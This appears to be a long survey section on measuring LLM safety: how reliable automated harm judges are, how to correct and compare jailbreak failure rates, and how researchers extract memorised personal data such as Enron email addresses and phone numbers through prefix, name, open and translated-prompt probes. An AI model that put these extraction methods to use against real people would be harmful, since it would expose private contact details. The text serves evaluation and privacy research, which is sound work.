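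In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between automated judges, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for one pair and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two. The overall trends were similar whichever judge the researchers used. A developer may therefore be able to trust a judge to identify the worse of two large sets of replies, but not to assess a single reply or give the exact failure rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

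These replies were unusually hard to judge, however. To save money, the researchers sent a reply to human labellers only if another automated judge had already flagged it. By the paper's counts, the labellers considered 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful, so the first judge had wrongly flagged most of the sample. The sample also leaves out the easy refusals that make up most replies in a campaign, and any failures that the first judge missed.

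One attack generated up to 10,000 replies per request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any of them. With so many replies, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will eventually flag an acceptable one. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers allowed for these false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that the model has failed.

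### Correcting for the judge's errors

In Perez and colleagues' zero-shot test, the classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies. Suppose that its recall was 80% and its false positive rate 2%. Both figures are assumptions made for this example. If *t* is the true failure rate, the flagged replies consist of the real failures that the classifier caught and the harmless replies that it flagged by mistake:

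flagged share = recall × *t* + false positive rate × (1 − *t*)

Rearranging gives

*t* = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate) = (0.037 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.022

The true failure rate would be about 2.2%. For 100,000 replies, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,744 | 436 | 2,180 |
| Harmless | 1,956 | 95,864 | 97,820 |
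| Total | 3,700 | 96,300 | 100,000 |

Only 47% of the flags are right, because failures are so rare.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the raw flagged share is an unbiased estimate only if the judge is perfect. With the error rates assumed here, the flagged share is too high when the true failure rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above.

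The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate, which is how often it flags harmless replies. With a false positive rate of 1%, the true failure rate would be 3.4%, and with 3%, it would be 0.9%. At 3.7%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. Recall matters less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2.2% to 2.9%. A developer who reports a low failure rate therefore needs to measure the false positive rate accurately.

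People can supply both error rates by checking a sample of the replies. A simple random sample is wasteful, because 1,000 replies would include only about 22 failures. It is more efficient to sample the flagged and unflagged replies separately and then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that people check 400 flagged replies and find 188 harmful (47%), then check 2,000 unflagged replies and find 9 harmful (0.45%). The calculation is:

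- Failures caught: 3.7% × 0.47 = 1.74% of all replies.
- Failures missed: 96.3% × 0.0045 = 0.43% of all replies.
- True failure rate: 1.74% + 0.43% = 2.17%.
- Recall: 1.74 ÷ 2.17 = 80%.
- False positive rate: the wrong flags are 3.7% × 0.53 = 1.96% of all replies, and dividing by the 97.8% that are harmless gives 2.0%.

The recall estimate is uncertain mainly because the sample of 2,000 unflagged replies contained only nine failures. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 0.85%, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 68% to 90%.

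Checks in published work are often much smaller. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had people check 76 replies that an automated judge had labelled unsafe and 76 it had labelled safe. On average, they relabelled 11.33% of the first group as safe and disagreed with 1.67% of the second, and the paper concludes that its judge was stricter than people. The judge appears to have caught about 98% of the harmful replies in this sample, but half of the sample was flagged. If the same percentages held in a campaign where the judge flagged 3.7% of replies, the missed failures would amount to 1.6% of all replies. The true failure rate would then be 4.9%, and recall would be only 67%. That estimate is unreliable because it depends on about one disputed reply among the 76 unflagged ones.

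Another approach is to collect a separate calibration set, in which every reply has both a human label and the judge's verdict. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how such a set gives direct estimates of both error rates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. By their variance formula, with a calibration set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless replies, the 2.2% in the example would be uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, however many replies the judge had scored. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. When failures are rare, it is better to label many more harmless replies than harmful ones, and Lee and colleagues describe how to choose the proportions using a small pilot sample.

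The correction still works if the calibration set has a different proportion of failures from the campaign, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with the attack, the target model and the subject, so it is safest to calibrate on replies from the campaign itself. Even then, the corrected rate only estimates how often the human labellers would have called a reply harmful, and other labellers might have judged differently.

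### When the tests find nothing

A campaign with no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If each reply fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 3,000 and *p* = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians know the shortcut as the rule of three:

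upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures over ten million replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used test sets. The largest had 2,100 items, so a clean result, with no failures, would put an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. For AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, the bound would be 0.57%. Kaur doesn't dismiss clean results, since 299 tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% and most of the sets are that big. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take nearly 30,000 tests.

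The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the later versions add little information. A standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

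If there are no recorded failures, the bound on the failure rate also depends on who judged the replies. An automated judge with a 2% false positive rate would flag about 60 of 3,000 harmless replies, so a clean result usually means that people have reviewed the flags and dismissed them. Nobody has reviewed the replies the judge passed, so any failures it missed remain uncounted. If its recall is 80%, the bound on the true failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

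The larger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A model may pass every test and still fail often on a kind of request that the test set leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use because no large public collection of real attacks was available. Test prompts may well resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary queries.

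The rule of three doesn't work for a skilled tester who adapts to each reply, because a hundred connected attempts by one person amount to a single trial. Kaur suggests asking how often the same procedure would succeed against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one. In an invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would also have broken 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation.

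### Comparing failure rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that there is often little support for concluding that one model is safer than another because its reported failure rate is lower. If one company reports a rate of 2% and another reports 6%, the two numbers may measure different things. Most of the paper's examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the problems apply equally to offensive replies.

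The prompts may differ, and some "harmful" prompts aren't harmful. One published study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts in the category for political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such prompts sensibly gets a high failure rate.

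The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. One study reported success rates of 89% for an attack method allowed 392 replies per prompt and 31% for a method allowed only one. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, with sampling set to be very random. When they counted a success if any of 50 replies complied, the rate was 83%. The original study had reported 31% for the single-reply attack, although with a different judge.

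Reports don't always specify what they count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The company had judged five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is what matters to users, from the published numbers.

Policies also differ. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, found no agreed definition of a successful attack. Even a shared policy and a shared judge may not make failure rates comparable, because the judge's error rates can vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Real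 judges do vary in this way, as other researchers had noticed when their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply for a harmful one.

One answer is to compare only successive versions of a model, using the same test set, number of attempts, policy and judge. Much of the uncertainty then affects both versions alike, so the change between them can be informative even if neither rate is accurate. Ford and colleagues did this with 726 hostile requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, half of which included images. They ran these prompts on four models and later on the models' successors. The failure rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell slightly for the other two pairs.

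Even this comparison is shaky. The raters changed from a group of 17 to a group of 12, and the paper gives GPT-4o's failure rate on text-only prompts as 4% in one place and 30% in another. The result also depends on the threshold for failure. The failure rates seem to count every rating above "not at all harmful". If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse count, the published totals give 15.2% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for GPT-5, so the newer model looks better, though Claude's rate still rises from 5.7% to 8.2%.

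A fixed test set also goes out of date because it can't include attacks that people invent later. Ford and colleagues' set was also limited to single-turn prompts in US English. If the set is public, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not, and the failure rate will then fall faster on the test than in use. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private. A fixed judge keeps applying an old policy after ideas of what is offensive have changed, and it may handle a newer model's style badly. If the judge is a commercial language model, the company that runs it may change or withdraw it without notice. Developers who saved the old replies can run a replacement judge on both old and new ones, which at least separates a change in the judge from a change in the model.

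## Searching a model for memorised personal data

Language models memorise a lot of harmless information, such as the spelling of common words. Testers searching for personal data need a narrower definition of memorisation, based on particular strings and how rare they were in the training data.

### Definitions of memorisation

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, defined memorisation in two steps. They call a string *s* extractable if there is some prompt *c* after which *s* is the model's most likely continuation of that length:

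s = arg max Pr(s′ | c), over all strings s′ as long as s

A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* of the documents in the training data. A phone number that appears fifty times on one web page and nowhere else has *k* = 1. Low values of *k* are the most worrying for privacy, because a private person's mobile number may be on only one page, while a company's switchboard number may be on thousands.

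Testers cannot compare every possible continuation of a long prompt, so they approximate the comparison with greedy decoding. The definition also has a loophole, because a model can reproduce almost any string if the prompt contains it and asks the model to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using short prompts.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) instead requires the prompt to come from the training data. It defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given a *k*-token passage that directly precedes *s* in the training data, produces *s* under greedy decoding. (Here *k* is a length, not a number of documents.) If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Subramani and colleagues tested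 email addresses and phone numbers in this way. Exact reproduction under greedy decoding is the most common measure of memorisation, both in research and in companies' reports on new models, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). One benchmark, described in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), applies both ideas by giving the model 50 tokens and asking for the next 50, using only passages that occur once in the Pile.

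Greedy decoding produces a single answer, whereas a chatbot's user can ask again and get a different one. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, use a definition that allows for this. A string is (*n*, *p*)-discoverable if *n* independent tries with the original preceding text produce it at least once with probability *p* or more. If one try succeeds with probability *q*, the condition is

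1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

If a particular phone number has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each reply (*q* = 0.1%), 693 tries would give an even chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,603 tries would give a 99% chance.

Luo and colleagues trained several models on the Enron emails, then prompted each one with the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. With 10,000 tries per prompt, an ordinary model of 1.1 billion parameters had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 email addresses, but only 5 phone numbers. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, reached that level for 16 addresses and no phone numbers, with the same size and training data. Enron's addresses follow a regular form, which may partly explain why more of them were produced than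 phone numbers.

When a model completes known training text under greedy decoding, memorisation is usually the simplest explanation, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues. But a model could plausibly predict a short string without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages it was not trained on. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be prediction. Many contact details are about as short, although random digits are much harder to predict than prose.

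Cooper and colleagues would call a string extractable only if its probability is higher than would be expected for comparable unseen text and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. A string can easily meet one condition but not the other. For one book, a 50-token passage needed a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷ to count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, but nobody could sample the model often enough to see a passage that unlikely.

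### What the tester knows

Testers search for personal data with three kinds of probe, which differ in how much the tester knows beforehand.

| Probe | The tester knows | Whom it imitates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix probe | The text just before the detail in the training data | An attacker who has the rest of the document, or a developer measuring the worst case | Training documents, and a model that will continue raw text |
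| Name probe | A person's name | Someone looking that person up | Replies, and a list of true details to compare them with |
| Open probe | Only the kind of detail, or nothing | An ordinary user, or an attacker who will take anyone's data | Replies, and a large body of text in which to look up the details |

All three methods can work with the model's replies alone, but more access makes them more efficient and informative. In a prefix probe, a reply shows only whether one try succeeded. If the tester can see the probability of each token in the document, a single run of the model gives the chance that it will produce the detail, without any sampling. A tester who has the model's weights can compute every probability, bypass the chat format and examine the model's internal activity.

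The prefix probe is close to the strongest test available. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) looked for better prompts for extracting text from a version of GPT-2 trained on Enron emails. Their optimised prompts took hundreds of times more queries to construct and barely outperformed the 50 tokens that preceded the text in the training data.

A prefix probe misses some memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared a prefix probe with an open probe on 16,647 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B. The prefix probe recovered 5,010. The open probe, which generated several hundred billion tokens from short snippets of Wikipedia, recovered 2,417, including 618 that the prefix probe had missed. The team suspected it missed these because it used only greedy decoding.

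A correct answer to a name probe is harder to interpret, because the model may have built the email address from the person's name, as it can with Enron addresses. Luo and colleagues cite a related argument that clues in the prompt have inflated estimates of how much personal data models memorise. For their own test, they removed any prompt that contained another email address.

### Personal data in GPT-2

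Carlini and colleagues ran the first large open probe, on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The search had three steps:

1. **Generate.** The team sampled 600,000 passages of 256 tokens. A third started from nothing, a third started from nothing with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third started from five to ten tokens of web text.
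2. **Rank.** A program sorted the passages by how likely they were to be memorised.
3. **Check.** The researchers took 1,800 of the high-ranking passages and searched for each one on Google. OpenAI then compared them with the training data.

The ranking started from perplexity, which is low when the model gives a text high probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity alone worked badly, because repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you" also scores low. Comparing GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability worked better. This second measure could be the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 or the size of the text after compression with zlib. A random-looking string that compresses poorly but has low perplexity under GPT-2 is probably memorised. With the best combination of starting point and ranking, 67% of the checked passages were memorised.

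The team found 604 distinct memorised passages. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. Some passages may be in both groups. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another listed the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

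The 604 passages are about 0.1% of the 600,000 generated, but the researchers checked only 1,800, so the true share was probably much higher. Their prompts also failed to extract much of what the model had stored. Of the 273 memorised passages they found by starting from web text, none reliably reappeared when they reused the same starting tokens, but nearly all did when the prompt contained all the text before the memorised part of the sample.

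Carlini and colleagues argued that a model's reproduction of personal details can be a problem even when the text was already public, because people share details for a purpose, such as handling enquiries about a software project, and a model can repeat them in an unrelated conversation. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the original web pages.

### Asking a chatbot for contact details

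Perez and colleagues searched for leaks in the same chatbot they had tested for offensive replies. They first checked its replies to their 500,000 zero-shot questions and flagged 1,709, about one in 300, that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. In 106 of these cases the question had asked for a quotation, and in 393 the reply put the copied words in quotation marks. Other replies presented copied text as the chatbot's own, including one that repeated a blogger's list of favourite books. In 821 cases the 13 words occurred only once in the training data, so the copying wasn't limited to famous quotations.

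A test for 13 shared words won't find a phone number that appears on its own. The team therefore had the red model write 100,000 questions asking for a person's phone number, and did the same for email addresses, US Social Security numbers and home addresses. They changed only the type of data named in the red model's prompt for each set. A program then searched the chatbot's replies for text in the right format and checked whether that text appeared in the training data.

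| Detail requested | Replies containing one | Distinct values | Values in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Home address | 1 | 1 | not reported |

Most of the details were not in the training data, and some of the matches could be coincidences. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 were apparently fakes such as 123-45-6789, and one might have been real. The only home address was "1234 main street". Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was unlikely to produce valid home addresses. That conclusion depends on how well the program recognised addresses, which vary in format much more than phone numbers do.

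About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention, poison control or customer service. The chatbot sometimes gave these numbers correctly, especially when they appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data. When a number appeared fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always gave it in the wrong context. In one reply, it gave a hospital's number as its own. People who call a number given in the wrong context take up the helpline's or hospital's time and delay other callers.

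Details that appeared exactly once in the training data pose the clearest danger to private people. The chatbot's replies included 72 such phone numbers, some of them real mobile numbers, and 130 such email addresses. In some cases, the chatbot gave out a rare email address when simply asked for it. Nobody had given the chatbot a passage from the training data, so an ordinary user could have received the same replies.

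### What alignment training hides

Nasr and colleagues automated the slowest part of the GPT-2 study, which was checking the results. They combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text and indexed it for fast automated search. They counted a run of 50 tokens as memorised if a model had copied it exactly from this text. They chose this length by comparing recent news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure.

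The team generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens were in passages copied from that data. The same kind of prompt gave 0.02% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the lowest rate of any model tested. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training gave 0.85%.

The low figure for ChatGPT was misleading. The researchers found an unusual type of request that made the chatbot abandon its conversational style and produce text resembling its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with $200 of queries. The published version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171 for the same $200. The researchers also recovered 23 passages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro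 for $113.

The team checked 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal data. They used search patterns and a language model to find possible personal details, then looked these up in the nine terabytes. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs, relating to dozens of people. These outputs all came from the attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often personal data appears in ordinary conversations. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real details. By contrast, only 17% of the distinct phone numbers in Perez and colleagues' test were in the training data. One likely reason is that their chatbot often invented a number to answer a question, while ChatGPT was copying whole stretches of web pages, including contact details.

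These figures probably understate the copying, since the nine terabytes did not include all of ChatGPT's training data. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copied text in 150, while the automatic method found it in 70.

The team then ran a prefix probe on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, giving it everything except the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. ChatGPT had itself produced all 1,000 passages in response to the unusual request, so they were still stored in it. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment training, the further training that makes a model behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. This training had made ChatGPT less likely to continue a document but had not removed the memorised text.

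A developer who runs prefix probes only on the finished chatbot could conclude that it has memorised almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues think that auditing the base model, before alignment training, might not have been difficult, but outsiders couldn't do so because OpenAI had not released that model.

These attacks date from 2023 and early 2024, and the request that worked on ChatGPT no longer does. The 2025 paper also describes a different method, which uses OpenAI's service for further training its models on customers' own data. In its strongest form, this method recovered training text in more than 23% of attempts and could target chosen documents, such as news articles. Nasr and colleagues expected this method to be harder to block.

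### Translating the prompt

Most extraction tests prompt the model in the language of the original document. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would also leak personal data when given a translated passage. They took 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from English web text in the Pile, and used a language model to translate the 200 tokens before each one into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They counted a leak only if the model under test then produced the detail exactly.

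The seven models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo (two sizes) and GPT-J were trained mainly on English text, including the Pile. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 (two sizes each) are multilingual, and their developers haven't said whether they used this part of the Pile. The table gives the number of leaks from translated prompts as a share of the number from the English originals. Each range covers all the models in the group and all four languages.

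| Detail | Multilingual models | Mainly English models |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | 61–91% | 23–45% |
| Email address | 43–69% | 12–17% |
| Phone number | 4–29% | 0.4–4% |

When prompted in English, GPT-J leaked 11% of the handles, 15% of the email addresses and 17% of the phone numbers in the test. Nazare and colleagues write that models leak handles far more often than email addresses, and email addresses more often than phone numbers. They are describing raw counts, and the test included three times as many handles as phone numbers. Leaked handles do survive translation best, followed by email addresses and then phone numbers.

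Nazare and colleagues checked whether the translations were already on the web, where the models could have trained on them. They searched for 200 translated passages of each type and found no exact match, and the most similar web text was only 47% similar. A more plausible objection is that a translated passage still contains names, from which a model could guess a handle or an email address. This would help explain why phone numbers, which are nearly impossible to guess, survived translation least often.

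A further test suggests that guessing is only part of the explanation. The researchers paraphrased the English passages, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the general meaning. For handles and email addresses, the paraphrases produced only a quarter to a third as many leaks as the originals. Paraphrases in the other languages produced about a tenth. If the model were only guessing from names and subject matter, an English paraphrase should have produced about as many leaks as the original. A close translation seems to keep something of the original wording that a paraphrase loses.

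The researchers also compared the models' internal activity for different versions of a passage, which requires access to the weights. In the multilingual models, close translations generally produced activity more similar to the original's than English paraphrases did, most clearly in the middle layers. The exception was German translations of passages containing phone numbers, which also had the lowest leak rates. Qwen2.5 3B produced any phone number at all for only 235 of the German prompts, compared with 2,409 of the French ones. The low German leak rates may therefore be due more to some feature of those translations than to the models having memorised the numbers less well.

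A developer who tests a multilingual model only in English will miss the effect of translated prompts. An attacker who remembers the gist of a document but not its wording will recover much less than these tests do.

### Measuring risk through an API

Many outside testers can reach a commercial model only through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive replies. Some APIs also return token probabilities or let testers control how the model picks tokens. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 offered neither, and Anthropic's Claude offered some control but no probabilities. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini offered control and gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

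Liu and colleagues measure extraction risk by the number of queries an attacker would need. An API is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if extracting any protected string of at least *l* tokens would take at least 2ᵇ queries on average. If *q*\* is the highest chance, over all the protected strings, that one query succeeds, then

b = −log₂ q\*

A *b* of 0 means the attacker can obtain at least one string in one query, and a *b* of 20 means even the easiest string takes about a million queries.

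To estimate *q*\*, the researchers use the rank of each correct token in the model's list of likely next tokens. If the correct token ranks fourth, three others are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 1/4, whatever settings the attacker chooses. For a whole string,

q ≤ (1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/rₗ)

where *r* is the rank of each token. Take a ten-token phone number in which eight tokens rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fourth. The chance of producing it in one query is at most 1/8, so an attacker would need at least eight queries on average. Real attackers would usually need more, because they would have to know the rank of every correct token to choose the best settings.

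Tests with fixed sampling settings can miss strings that other settings would reveal. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages of web text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step could recover only about 1.5% of the passages, even with 100,000 tries each. That setting can never produce a passage containing a token ranked 41st or lower. Because the researchers used open models to control how much information the tester saw, their results don't measure the risk of any company's actual API.

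Developers sometimes rely on an indirect test called membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that a good result on this test doesn't guarantee a low extraction risk, or the reverse. A model may readily produce a switchboard number that appears on thousands of pages, but this doesn't show whether any one of those pages was in the training data. A rare passage may leave a detectable trace in the model and still be too improbable for anyone to extract. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee a low extraction risk either, because it sets no fixed limit on how often the model produces a given string.

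The number of protected strings also matters, because many attackers don't care whose data they get. If there are *M* strings, the chance that one query produces any of them can be as high as *M* × 2⁻ᵇ. With a million email addresses and a *b* of 20, that limit is about 95%, although extracting a particular address would take at least a million queries. To guarantee a chance below one in a thousand per query, the developer would need a *b* of about 30.

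## Checking whether a disclosed detail is real and memorised

When a probe produces a phone number, the tester still has to find out whether the number is real and how it got into the reply.

### Possible origins

The model may have memorised the number, invented it by picking digits in the right format, or guessed it from a pattern, for instance by changing the last digit of a fax number in the prompt. It may also have copied the number from something the user typed earlier in the conversation or, in a product that searches the web, from a page in the search results.

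| Origin | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | The number matches nothing in the training data, the search results or the conversation, and changes from one try to the next | It may still be somebody's number |
| Guessed | The prompt contains most of the detail, or the model does equally well on details it never saw in training | Memorised details often follow patterns too |
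| Memorised | The exact number is in the training data and nothing in the prompt hints at it | A lucky guess can also match |
| Retrieved | The number is in the logged search results and disappears when search is off | The model may have memorised it as well |
| Supplied by the user | The number appears earlier in the conversation | A judge who sees only the last reply will miss it |

A developer with full logs can search the conversation and the retrieved pages for the number, then rerun the prompt with web search switched off. If the number still appears and the user didn't supply it, the developer can look for it in the training data. A match shows only that the model could have memorised the number.

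An outside tester can usually see only the replies, because companies seldom publish their training data and a product may run a search without showing the results. Looking up a disclosed number on the web is a poor substitute for seeing that data. The page the model learned from may no longer be online, as was the case for some of GPT-2's, and if the number is still online, the model could have got it from training or from a search.

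Repetition is more informative, because a model that picks digits at random should almost never produce the same ten-digit number twice. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that as the messages kept coming, the Spanish engineer whose number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out began to doubt that it was a random error. Two companies' products are very unlikely to invent the same number independently, but both could have used the same web page or similar training data. The details in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) were out of date, which fits an old training document and an old web page equally well.

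### Counting only verified details

Researchers who want certainty use models with public training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven such models with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters: four from the Pythia family, two sizes of GPT-Neo, and GPT-J. All seven were trained on the Pile, which includes a processed copy of the Enron emails. The processing had removed some email addresses and phone numbers, so the team listed every one that appeared in both the original emails and the Pile's copy. This gave them 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers to check the models' replies against.

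They used three styles of prompt, which assume different amounts of knowledge:

- a blank email header, with lines such as "From:" and "Subject:" left empty;
- a targeted sentence with no real person in it, such as "please send an email to";
- the first twelve words of a real Enron email that contains a listed detail.

Each model received 5,000 prompts in each style, and the team ran every combination three times with different random seeds. That made 63 runs and 315,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. A program searched only the text the model added, so a detail in the prompt didn't count. It counted each detail once per run, however often it appeared.

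The team took its reference setting from an earlier study, which used GPT-Neo 1.3B with targeted sentences and reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers without this check. In the new runs, which used somewhat different settings, the model wrote an average of 1,632 distinct strings formatted as email addresses, of which only 27 (1.7%) were on the Enron list. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 were on the list. Counting every string in the right format would have given about sixty times as many leaks as the team could verify.

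The 27 is a lower bound on the number of real addresses, because the team checked only against Enron. The rest of the Pile contains millions of email addresses from mailing lists, research papers and company web pages. If the model reproduced one of those, the team counted it among the 1,632 but not the 27. Some of the 1,605 unverified strings may therefore be real, but the experiment can't show how many.

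But Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have produced a verified address by following a common pattern such as first.last@enron.com, so 27 is not a lower bound on the number of *memorised* addresses.

Phone numbers are harder to guess, but how much harder depends on what the model has learned. In North American numbers, the area code and the three digits after it each start with a digit from 2 to 9, which leaves about 6.4 billion possibilities. If the model had picked 939 of these at random, the expected number of matches with the Enron list would be

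939 × 27,262 ÷ 6,400,000,000 ≈ 0.004

Pure chance therefore can't explain 15 matches. But if a model has learned the first six digits that a company's phones share, only 10,000 numbers remain, and if 2,000 of those are in the training data, one guess in five will match. A verified phone number is good evidence that the model learned something from the training data, but the model may not have learned the whole number.

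### Model size, prompts and repetition

Larger models produced many more verified details. The table shows the average number of verified email addresses per run.

| Model | Blank header | Targeted sentence | Opening of a real email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 |
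| GPT-J 6B | 374 | 114 | 413 |

The four Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they share their training data and design. With blank headers, the 1.4-billion-parameter model produced about 40 times as many real addresses as the 160-million-parameter model, although it is only about nine times as large. The larger models also wrote fewer false addresses for each real one. Verified addresses made up 0.3% of all email-like strings from the smallest Pythia, 4.1% from the largest and 7.5% from GPT-J.

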